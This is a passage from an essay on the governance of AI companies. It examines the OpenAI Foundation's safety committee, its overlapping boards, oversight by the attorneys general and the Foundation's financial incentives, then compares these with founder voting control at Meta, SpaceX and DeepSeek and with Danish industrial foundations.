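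The power to delay a model is also easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board tried to use in 2023. Employees who would resign over the dismissal of a popular chief executive may accept a three-month delay, particularly if the committee explains its concerns. Because the committee can act on one model at a time, it has less need to threaten anyone's job.

The committee's weak point is its dependence on the rest of the Foundation's board, since a board can normally change who sits on its committees. The memorandum requires the Foundation to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but not about replacing its members. If the board wanted a release to go ahead, it could leave the committee's powers unchanged and appoint members who would approve the release.

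The power to halt a release also comes too late to prevent damage that a model does during training or testing. The incidents that led OpenAI to pause some of its training in 2026 showed that this can happen. The committee oversees safety during development too and can demand precautions then, but to do so it has to know what is happening inside the company.

### The same people on two boards

A charity that controls a company is supposed to supervise it, but most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors have also been directors of the company they supervise. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and the Foundation announced that the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both.

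A director who has approved a release at the company is unlikely to judge it very differently when she later reviews it for the charity. She may also feel a loyalty to colleagues and managers that an outsider would not. The memorandum addresses this with annual training, which teaches directors who sit on both boards that their duties are to the mission and not to private interests. This training can remind a conscientious director which role she is in, but it can't provide an independent view of the release.

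The overlap has an advantage. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, a Foundation director who also sits on the company's board sees the same plans and results as the rest of that board. The Foundation can also call on the company's staff, research and models without paying for them. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

The attorneys general tried to make the safety committee slightly more independent of the company while keeping it informed. Its chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend all meetings of the company's board without a vote and receives whatever information the company's directors receive. The committee's other members may sit on both boards.

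OpenAI also promised that a second Foundation director would give up any seat on the company's board by 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, one of Anthropic's first trustees, to its board. California's version of the promise refers to a director already in office in October 2025, so Christiano's arrival would not by itself satisfy it, even if he sits only on the Foundation's board. Delaware's version requires only that two directors, including Kolter, stay off the company's board.

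Two directors who sit only on the charity's board can ask questions and raise the alarm. They can't outvote the others, so the charity's independence still depends mainly on how the directors who sit on both boards behave.

### What the attorneys general can enforce

A charity's beneficiaries usually can't sue its directors, but unlike the people a PBC harms, they have a public official to represent them. In Delaware that official is the attorney general. The state's Department of Justice identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity as "all of humanity".

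California's memorandum gives its attorney general several ways to keep watch:

- The Foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change and send the Foundation the bill.
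- A committee of the Foundation's board is available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company are available every quarter.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission every year, which is more than Delaware law asks of a PBC.

Neither party can end the memorandum without the other's consent, and disputes about it go to a court in San Francisco. An attorney general could therefore sue if the Foundation sold its control without notice or secretly took away the committee's power to halt releases.

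But the memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto. Twenty-one days is enough time to object, negotiate or ask a judge to intervene, but not to investigate a complicated transaction thoroughly. Most decisions that affect the public don't trigger a notice. If the safety committee approves a model after a careless discussion, the attorney general may hear about it months later or never. It would also be difficult to prove in court that the directors had neglected the mission, because people can disagree in good faith about what benefits humanity.

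The attorneys general are also elected officials, who answer to the voters of their own states rather than to humanity as a whole. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and OpenAI's first commitment in it is to keep its headquarters there. An official who wants a company to stay may hesitate to press it hard. Even so, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the charity's control after the two attorneys general objected, a result that no shareholder or customer had achieved.

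### A charity with most of its wealth in one company

The Foundation received 26% of the company at the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%. In a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, the Foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion. It had begun the year with about $14 million. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's report, which calls the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets.

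The Foundation's percentage falls whenever the company sells new shares to others. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money (OpenAI, 2026). If all of that bought new shares, existing holders kept 730/852 of their previous percentage, which would have reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22.3%. A later $15 billion round, which Interfax-Ukraine reports valued the company at $1.25 trillion, would have reduced the stake to about 22%, worth roughly $275 billion. The true percentage may be somewhat lower, because new shares for employees also dilute it.

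The Foundation's share of the company has shrunk while the value of its holding has roughly doubled, which supports Taylor's point that the company's growth funds the charity. The Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI.

The OpenAI Foundation has spent little of that so far. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, although it received its stake only in October of that year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, adds that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the latest eight months of 2026 and has paid out several hundred million. At that pace it would take almost 17 years to commit the $25 billion. The foundation does not count as a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that private foundations must pay out roughly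 5% of their assets a year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion a year.

One reason for the slow start is that the Foundation's wealth is mostly in shares. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that the Foundation can't hand out shares in a private company as if they were cash. In the same article, Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, asks whether the Foundation is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

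A charity in this position has a strong reason to want profit, even if its directors are unselfish. Suppose that holding back a model for six months would cut OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion. The Foundation would lose about $27.5 billion. If it could save one life for every $10,000 it gave away (an invented figure), the delay would seem to mean 2.75 million fewer lives saved, whereas a greedy owner would lose only money. The more good the directors believe their grants will do, the harder they may find it to give up that money to avoid a disaster that might never happen.

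Defenders can rightly answer that these lives are real and that the directors would be wrong to ignore them. But the Foundation, like any shareholder, can lose no more than the value of its stake, however much harm the model does. Its directors will therefore underestimate a very large harm if they judge a release by its effect on their grant budget.

The charter's rule on safety should prevent this, because it bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests, and the Foundation is a shareholder. But a director could argue that money for curing diseases benefits humanity and is therefore part of the mission. Under that reading, directors could consider the share price after all. The rule's wording doesn't clearly settle the point, and no court seems likely to settle it soon.

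The Foundation's right to additional shares creates a further incentive to take risks. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive significant extra equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. For example, one strategy might be certain to raise the price ninefold, while another has an even chance of raising it eighteenfold or making the shares worthless. An ordinary shareholder's average return would be the same under both, but the Foundation would do better on average with the second, because only that one could bring it the extra shares.

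### What the charity gave up

Critics of the restructuring accuse OpenAI of moving wealth from the charity to investors. Under the old structure, the charity would have received everything above the caps on investors' returns. It exchanged that claim for ordinary equity and the right to more shares. Musk, who owns a rival company, called this kind of change "stealing a charity" and sought $150 billion in damages in a lawsuit. That figure is not an independent valuation of what the charity lost.

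Whether the exchange was fair depends on how rich one expects OpenAI to become. Suppose the caps allowed investors and employees to receive $200 billion in total before the charity received anything. (This figure is invented, and the table leaves out later dilution and the right to extra shares.)

| Total profits ever paid out | Charity's share under the caps | Charity's share with 26% of the equity |
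|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $26 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The charity gains from exchanging the caps for equity if OpenAI is moderately successful, but loses heavily if OpenAI transforms the economy. If the only possible outcomes were $100 billion and $5 trillion, the charity would lose on average as long as the chance of $5 trillion was above about 0.7%. At a 2% chance, the caps would be worth $96 billion to the charity and the equity about $51 billion, so it would have given up roughly $45 billion.

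OpenAI's founders always said that AGI might create wealth on that scale, and the cap was meant to ensure that the public received most of it. A critic can fairly say that the charity sold its claim on the outcome it existed for.

OpenAI argues that the caps made it harder to raise the money it needed. Taylor argues that the new structure gives the charity "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". If refusing ordinary equity had halved the chance of the $5 trillion outcome from 2% to 1%, the caps would have been worth only $48 billion, slightly less than the equity at a 2% chance, and the exchange would have been reasonable for the charity. The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody can observe how well OpenAI would have done with the caps.

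The attorneys general examined the price. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to advise on it, and California agreed not to object on the condition that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the charity. Neither office's announcement included the calculations. The outside review makes a giveaway less likely, but the public can't check what probability, if any, the advisers gave to the outcomes in which the charity lost most.

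### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit might have resolved some of these questions. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of enriching themselves at the charity's expense. He sought damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*.

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, a federal jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, so he had to show that the harm happened after a date in 2021 or 2022, depending on the claim. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier and that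 he was trying to sabotage a competitor.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal. International Business Times describes an appeal in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing secrets about data centres.

Time limits of this kind make it hard to challenge mission drift, the gradual move away from a founding purpose. Creating a subsidiary, taking a large investment and adding a commercial product can each look defensible at the time. A donor who sues at the first step may seem to be overreacting, but by the time the pattern is obvious, it may be too late to sue. An attorney general who reviews a change before it takes effect, as Jennings and Bonta did, avoids that problem.

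### Control after a listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. The company said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has said he thinks the company will be ready to list in 2027 (Sostav, *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*).

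Because the filing is confidential, outsiders can't see what voting rights it would give new shareholders. Under the 2025 terms, a listing does not end the Foundation's control. The company would need the Foundation's approval to sell the public any shares that carry a vote on directors, and California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice of any change of control. Investors could still press for such a change if OpenAI badly needed their money, and the Foundation's directors would have to decide whether to resist.

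A listing would also make it much easier for the Foundation to sell its shares. The memorandum ties the Foundation's control to the Class N shares and sets no minimum stake, so the Foundation could apparently sell most of its equity and still appoint every director. It would then have cash for grants, and a fall in OpenAI's share price would no longer threaten its charitable work. But it would miss any later gains on the shares it sold, and a board that expects OpenAI to become far more valuable may not accept that.

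## Founders who keep the votes

Many technology founders have sold most of their companies to investors but kept the votes. The OpenAI Foundation would be in a similar position if it sold most of its shares and went on appointing every director. But the Foundation has a charitable purpose, and two attorneys general oversee it. A founder usually has no such purpose or supervisor, so the public depends mainly on one person's aims and judgement.

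### Majority control with a small stake

Suppose a founder owns 40 million shares with ten votes each, and investors own 60 million with one vote each. She has 87% of the votes. The company then sells 200 million new one-vote shares to pay for growth. Her share of the profits falls from 40% to about 13%, but she still has 61% of the votes. The company could sell almost 140 million more before she lost her majority, and by then she would own about 9% of it. If her shares carried twenty votes each, she could keep control with less than 5% of the company. If the company sold shares with no votes instead, there would be no limit, because selling them would not dilute her votes.

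Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that in April Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes and about 13.5% of the shares. He could sell nearly a third of his shares and still outvote all other shareholders combined, assuming the shares he sold lost their extra votes, as such shares usually do when sold.

Musk has a firmer hold on SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026 and listed in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he would have about 82% of the votes after the offering. Holders of the ten-vote shares also elect most of the board as a separate class, so he controls those seats as long as he has most of that class's votes. Unless the charter sets a minimum stake, he could therefore sell much more of his company than Zuckerberg could and still control the board. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which the overseers of several funds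 complained that only holders of the ten-vote shares, a class Musk controls, could remove him as chief executive, chair or director.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns enough of the company that he doesn't need shares with extra votes. Press reports based on Chinese company records put his stake at about 84% in early 2025. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek has no public shareholders to inform, so outsiders know much less about its owners' rights than about those of owners at Meta or SpaceX.

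The last column of the table shows how much a founder loses when his decision costs the company $1 billion. The figure for Musk's stake comes from The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) and predates the listing.

| Founder | Share of votes | Share of the company | Founder's part of a $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg (Meta) | 60.8% | About 13.5% | $135 million |
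| Musk (SpaceX) | About 82% | About 42% | $420 million |
| Liang (DeepSeek) | A majority | About 84% | $840 million |

A large stake makes a founder careful with the company's money, which is good for the other shareholders. But it also makes public-spirited decisions more expensive for him, as it did for the sole owner of the cement works who refused to buy the filter. Zuckerberg owns a smaller share of his company than Liang does of his, so he could protect the public at less cost to himself if he wanted to.

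### Why investors might trust a founder

Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani gave the best-known defence of founder control in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They start with an entrepreneur who believes her idea is worth more than other people think but can't prove it. If investors can dismiss her, they may do so at the first bad results, because a good plan that needs more time looks much like a bad plan. She therefore wants the final say, and investors may accept this because they share in the profits if she is right. Goshen and Hamdani's examples include Henry Ford, who fell out with the backers of his early companies when they wanted cars to sell before he was satisfied with the design.

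The argument fits AI safety fairly well. Ordinary shareholders can see the revenue lost this year to a six-month delay but not the accident it prevented, so they might replace a chief executive who kept ordering such delays. A founder with a majority of the votes could ignore their objections. She may also expect to run the company for decades, and people will associate her name with whatever it does.

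Meta's board defends the company's extra-vote shares on the grounds that they let it focus on the long term. In 2025 Meta spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its costs, on Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, which had lost money for years. Few chief executives could have continued for so long if shareholders had been able to remove them. Zuckerberg could presumably spend as much on safety, but we can't tell from his voting control whether he will.

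The bargain Goshen and Hamdani describe also depends on consent. Investors who doubt the founder can refuse to buy, or pay less for shares with weak voting rights. People who might suffer from an AI company's mistakes get no similar compensation for the risk, and most of them never had the chance to refuse it.

### When the founder is wrong

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel took the opposing view in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). They accepted that a founder may be the best person to run a young company, but argued that this advantage usually fades as the market changes and the founder ages. They pointed to Sumner Redstone, who controlled about 80% of the votes at the media company Viacom with about 10% of its shares. When he was in his nineties, people close to him fought in court over whether he was still mentally competent.

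A founder's incentives can worsen even if her judgment stays good. Suppose a decision would cost the company $1 billion but bring the founder fame, or the pleasure of beating a rival, that she values at $200 million. If she owns 40% of the company, she loses $400 million and turns it down. Once her stake has fallen to 10%, she loses only $100 million and goes ahead, with her votes still protecting her.

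She also has little reason to give those votes up. If equal voting rights would add $10 billion to the company's value, a founder with 10% of the equity would gain $1 billion but lose control. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore wanted extra votes to expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders voted to extend them. A 2026 proposal at Meta, quoted in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, recommended phasing out the extra votes within about seven years. Meta's board opposed it.

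Anthropic's founders have some power over one another. The Straits Times reports that a founder can lose her place in the Founder LLC for "cause" or for selling too many shares. At Meta and SpaceX, no comparable group of colleagues shares the founder's votes.

### What studies of founder control measure

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick studied American companies with two classes of share, using data from 1995 to 2002. Companies were worth more relative to their assets when insiders had a larger share of the profits, and less when insiders had more votes, particularly where the votes far exceeded the share of profits. This fits Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, but it could also be because founders of weaker companies are keener to protect themselves with extra votes. Gompers and his colleagues used statistical methods to allow for that possibility,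 but such methods rarely rule it out.

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, tracks companies that listed with unequal votes and similar companies that gave every share one vote. The companies with unequal votes were worth more at listing, but the advantage disappeared within roughly six to nine years. The gap between insiders' votes and their share of the profits tended to widen over the same period. Founder control may therefore help a company when it is young but harm it later, which is consistent with the arguments on both sides of the debate.

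Other evidence favours the founders. The index company MSCI found in 2018 that shares in companies with unequal votes had beaten the market over the previous decade, when a few technology giants did extremely well. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other studies, because investors who pay less for a share with weak rights can earn a higher return on it.

All of these studies measure how well shareholders did. A company that raises its share price by making its app harder for teenagers to put down counts as a success in every one of them. The studies can't show whether founder control is good for the public, and they don't cover companies whose products might cause a catastrophe.

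Pascual Berrone and colleagues compared 194 American companies in *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (2010) and found that those under family control polluted less than the rest, especially when their operations were concentrated in one area. A family that lives near its factory probably cares what the neighbours think. This supports the idea that personal reputation can restrain an owner, but family control is not the same as holding extra votes, and the people an AI system harms may live far from its developer.

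### Child safety at Meta

Meta offers a more direct test, because its other shareholders spent years asking for more protection for children. *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), a filing by Proxy Impact, which campaigned for the shareholders' child safety proposals, counts the votes of shareholders outside management. The proposals won 56%, 57%, 54% and 59% of those votes from 2021 to 2024, but Zuckerberg's shares defeated them every time.

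The official count makes such support look weak. If Zuckerberg casts 61% of all votes against a proposal and everyone else also votes, the proposal can win 59% of the remaining votes and still get only 23% of the total. In 2026 another shareholder asked Meta to publish results for each class of share, which would show outsiders' views more clearly. The board opposed that too, calling it unnecessary.

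Proxy Impact also writes that Zuckerberg rejected a formal internal proposal to ban beauty filters on Instagram after Meta's own research had linked them to harm in teenagers. This was one of the allegations against Meta in court, and Scientific American reports that the company denied all wrongdoing.

In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every American state. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement at up to $17.1 billion and a separate one with Texas at more than $1 billion. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) reports that Meta owes $12.19 billion of the main sum over ten years and will owe the rest only if other platforms accept similar terms. China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge has approved the main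 agreement.

Under the settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also stop showing these users cosmetic surgery filters and the number of likes on posts. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

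Zuckerberg bears about 13.5% of the cost through his shares, or roughly $2.4 billion if Meta pays the full $18 billion. That is a lot of money, but the payments come years after the warnings. The main settlement would cost Meta at most $1.7 billion a year, and the company made $83 billion in operating profit in 2025, so even a controller who foresaw the bill might have kept the features that brought teenagers back.

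His votes may not explain all of this. Shareholder proposals of this kind are usually only requests, so an ordinary board could also have ignored them. But an ordinary board that ignored a majority year after year would have risked losing its seats, and Meta's directors faced no such risk. Competition also mattered. Meta (2026) argued that the new limits would work properly only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. A Los Angeles jury had found YouTube negligent alongside Meta in March, and YouTube belongs to Alphabet, whose founders also hold most of the votes.

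### Musk's changing purposes

Goshen and Hamdani argue that founders keep control so that they can pursue one vision to the end, but Musk has changed the stated purpose of his AI company several times. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. Its legal purpose was to benefit society and the environment, but it gave up that purpose a year later. xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company less than a year later.

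SpaceX now describes its mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars", according to Fortune (2026). The mission still mentions understanding the universe, but nothing in it replaces the promise to society and the environment. SpaceX's prospectus describes both mergers as deals between companies under common control, which means that Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller each time.

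Musk might answer that all these companies serve one aim, because people on Mars could survive a disaster that destroyed civilisation on Earth. If he is right, the benefit to humanity could be enormous. But an aim broad enough to cover rockets, a chatbot and a social network can justify almost any decision, so nobody can use it to show that he has gone wrong. The goals tied to his pay don't provide a clear test either. Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026) reports that he could receive up to a billion more shares for meeting goals that include the Mars settlement, but none of the goals it mentions concerns AI safety. A billion shares would be worth $135 billion at the listing price of $135.

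A controller can also choose which state's law applies to him. SpaceX moved its registration from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, two weeks after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, no longer had the votes to control it after they sold it to Google in 2014. They later tried to recover some independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had negotiated for years over a new legal structure, possibly of the kind that nonprofit groups use. They reportedly thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks without agreeing.

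Google's parent, Alphabet, had good commercial reasons to refuse. DeepMind was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Alphabet had written off about £1.1 billion of its debt in 2019. Few owners would pay for research on that scale and then hand over control of the results. But Larry Page and Sergey Brin had enough votes to approve the plan even if every other shareholder objected. It isn't publicly known how much either of them had to do with the decision.

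Supporters of founder control can fairly say that DeepMind's founders would have been better able to protect their mission if they had kept their votes, though they would also have needed money from someone else. The case also shows that founders free to ignore the market may not want to limit their own company's power.

It is harder to say whether the public lost anything. In 2021, after the talks had failed, DeepMind released its predictions of protein structures for free, and scientists around the world now use them. But DeepMind's founders had reportedly got Google to promise in 2014 that it would not use their technology for military purposes, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. An independent DeepMind could have kept its own ban, though people disagree about whether such a ban is good for the public.

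### Promises to give the money away

Some founders try to show that money is not their motive by promising most of their wealth to charity. An Anthropic co-founder with about $20 billion in shares would still have about $4 billion after keeping the pledge to give away 80%. Dario Amodei's own stake may be smaller than the 245 million shares listed for him. According to Financial Express, that figure includes stock options and some shares that he may only vote on behalf of others.

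The pledge leaves her less to spend on herself, but she probably wouldn't notice. At 3% a year, $4 billion provides $120 million a year indefinitely. An employee who gave away 80% of $5 million would feel the loss much more.

The pledge barely affects her power, because giving away billions doesn't reduce her vote in the Founder LLC. She also keeps her status and her belief in the company's mission. People who have given up a fortune may trust their own motives more, and so find it harder to admit that they want to win.

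The pledge also leaves her with an interest in the share price. If a delayed release cut the price by 10%, she would lose about $400 million and her chosen causes would lose about $1.6 billion. If she cares as much about those causes as about her own wealth, the pledge doesn't change her incentive to release the model. If she cares more about the causes, the pledge strengthens that incentive, for the same reason that applies to the directors of the OpenAI Foundation.

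The seven founders' listed shares were worth about $141 billion at the offering price, so their pledges come to roughly $113 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected the AI companies' listings to bring nonprofits large amounts of new money. Some of it could pay for work that the public badly needs. But some would probably go to groups that test AI models or campaign for stricter laws, and those groups may hesitate to criticise a company whose founders fund them.

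Zuckerberg's giving shows that a donor can give up the financial interest in shares and still vote them. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares in their lifetimes, mainly through a company they control. Meta's proxy statement shows that he still votes the 109 million shares, carrying ten votes each, held by one such company, CZI Holdings. He also votes about 640,000 ordinary shares that belong to a charity, CZ Biohub, although he has no financial interest in them.

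These promises are difficult to enforce. American courts will sometimes enforce a pledge to a particular charity, especially if the charity has spent money relying on it. A general promise to support good causes gives no particular charity an obvious right to sue. Anthropic's founders made theirs in a prospectus, so investors might have a claim if the founders never meant it. But that would be hard to prove, and a founder who did mean it may change her mind years later.

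The record of earlier pledges isn't encouraging. Since 2010 many billionaires, including Musk and Zuckerberg, have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their wealth. By its own terms, it is a moral commitment, not a contract. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, reviewed the original American signatories in 2025 and counted only one living couple who had already met the pledge. Others still have time, but most had become richer since signing, despite their donations.

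A founder who wanted to bind herself could transfer the shares now to a charity whose directors she does not choose. She could not take them back, and the charity could sell them, after which it would have no financial stake in Anthropic's share price. But if gifts count toward the limit on selling shares, a founder who gives too much too soon could lose her place in the Founder LLC, which she needs to act as a steward.

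## How stewards behave over decades and who corrects them

Many founders in northern Europe have permanently given their companies to industrial foundations, some more than a century ago. An industrial foundation is a self-governing charity that controls an operating company. The founder usually hands over his shares, with their votes, near the end of his life. Denmark has more than 1,300 of these foundations, and about 400 of them own companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. The companies include the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg.

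### A gift that nobody can take back

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) explains how Danish foundation ownership works. The founder cannot take back what he gives the foundation. He picks the first board and writes a charter that sets out the foundation's purposes. After that, the directors usually choose their own successors. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can sell it or demand dividends from it. A bidder can't buy the company unless the foundation agrees, and many charters require the foundation to keep a majority.

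The directors hold no shares or options in the company and their pay averages about $13,000 a year, so they have very little money at stake. Their average age is 64, so few are hoping to impress a future employer. Standard theories of corporate governance predict that such companies will do badly, because nobody who loses money from poor management can remove the people responsible.

Most charters mention good causes, but usually after the company. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint maker, is typical. The foundation must first secure the business's continuation and development, and may then spend its profits on cultural, scientific and humanitarian causes. Neither clause mentions people the business might harm.

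The form is rare in the United States because a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt from that limit because it does not count as a private foundation.

### Longer lives and steadier finances

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012.

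| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Closed or merged into another company | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Part of the assets paid for with owners' money instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Chance of lasting more than 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Companies alive at age 30 that had gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |
| Senior managers leaving each year, per company | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The last row shows more departures at foundation-owned companies, but these companies are larger and have more managers to lose. After allowing for size, Thomsen and colleagues found about 0.07 fewer departures a year than at other companies, which fits the idea that foundations are patient. The difference disappeared when a company lost money, because departures then rose by about 0.09 more at foundation-owned companies than elsewhere. After a loss, managers were also more likely to leave foundation-owned companies than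 family companies, perhaps because family owners find it hard to dismiss themselves or their relatives.

Earlier comparisons, which Hansmann and Thomsen summarise, found that foundation-owned Danish companies earned about the same return on equity as family companies and companies with many shareholders, and that their profits fluctuated less. Large foundation-owned companies did better than their peers, and small ones did worse. In Germany, foundation-owned companies performed somewhat worse than similar family companies, according to *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany*.

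Hansmann and Thomsen also studied 110 Danish foundations to find out why some run their companies more profitably than others. Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4% a year on their assets, while those that shared more earned 3.8%. Returns were highest when one or two of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, which gave the foundation some inside knowledge while keeping the two boards distinct. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

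More profitable companies may find it easier to recruit separate boards. To test this, Hansmann and Thomsen scored each foundation on its distance from the company, counting separate boards and offices, outside shareholders and similar features. Higher scores in 1998 predicted higher profits in 2003 to 2008, but higher profits in 1998 did not predict higher scores later. That makes it more likely that distance improves supervision. But a board that is good at noticing falling profits may be no better than others at noticing harm to outsiders.

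### Were these companies stronger from the start?

The survival rates at 40 years overstate the benefit of foundation ownership, because a company has to survive long enough for its founder to give it away. A typical company might be about 30 years old when the foundation receives it. Counting only from age 30 removes that advantage and still leaves a large gap between foundation-owned companies and others. But founders rarely set up a foundation to preserve a failing business, so the companies they gave were probably healthier than average at that age.

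The survival figures also treat a merger as the end of a company. A foundation that refuses to sell does well on that measure even when a merger would have been better for customers and staff. Family owners often refuse to sell too, and Thomsen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between family-owned and foundation-owned companies in how often they closed or merged.

Denmark's savings banks provide a partial test of foundation ownership, because no founder selected them for it. A 1988 law let these banks become companies controlled by new foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009, and some collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks. The law had required most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, until Denmark dropped the rule in 2011. Banks are fragile and the crisis was severe, but the failures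 show that foundation ownership does not by itself make a company careful.

Much of this research also depends on money from foundations. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Corrigendum*, disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research project behind their study. Several of their results reflect poorly on foundations, so the funding is no reason to dismiss the work, but researchers without such funding should repeat it.

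### Patience and care for outsiders

An owner who expects to keep the company forever can wait fifteen years for safety research to pay for itself. But patience gives the owner no reason to prevent harm that the company will never have to pay for. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) suggests that foundation ownership could make companies more socially responsible, though the evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence on how long these companies survive.

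Workers are the best-studied group. Thomsen and colleagues scored companies on hiring, wage growth and job cuts, and found no significant difference between foundation-owned companies and others. *Foundation owned firms* (Draheim and Franke, 2017) found that German foundation-owned companies employed more labour than similar companies. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* reports that foundation-owned companies hired and fired at about the same rate as family companies.

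Some examples on emissions are striking, but little evidence isolates the effect of ownership. In 2021 Maersk ordered eight large ships that could run on methanol as well as oil, and said this would add 10 to 15% to their price. A foundation that holds most of the votes can approve such an expense without worrying about a takeover. But many of Maersk's biggest customers had promised to cut their own emissions, so an ordinary owner might have bought the ships too.

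Tobacco and alcohol are a harder test, because these products harm people even when companies sell them legally and honestly. The Augustinus Foundation supports music, art and research, and has long been the largest shareholder in Scandinavian Tobacco Group, which makes cigars and pipe tobacco. The Carlsberg Foundation funds scientific research, and has about 30% of the brewer's shares and roughly three quarters of the votes. The World Health Organization attributes more than 7 million deaths a year to tobacco and 2.6 million to alcohol.

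Selling the shares would not help drinkers or smokers much, because the new owner would sell the same products. The foundations could do more good by keeping the shares and using their influence to limit marketing or make the products weaker. If that cost Carlsberg $100 million in profit, its foundation would have about $30 million less for science. Scientists would notice the lost grants at once, but the health benefit would be harder to see because nobody could identify the people who had avoided liver disease.

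The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints all of the Carlsberg Foundation's directors, which prevents the board from choosing its own members. But an outside body protects the public only if its own interests are close to the public's. The academy's members work in fields that the foundation funds, so they have more reason to protect the brewery's dividends than to protect the people who drink its beer.

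### Hershey: a school, a town and a chocolate company

In 1918 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey gave most of his fortune to a trust for a Pennsylvania school he had founded for orphans. The school later admitted other children in need. The trust still controls the Hershey Company.

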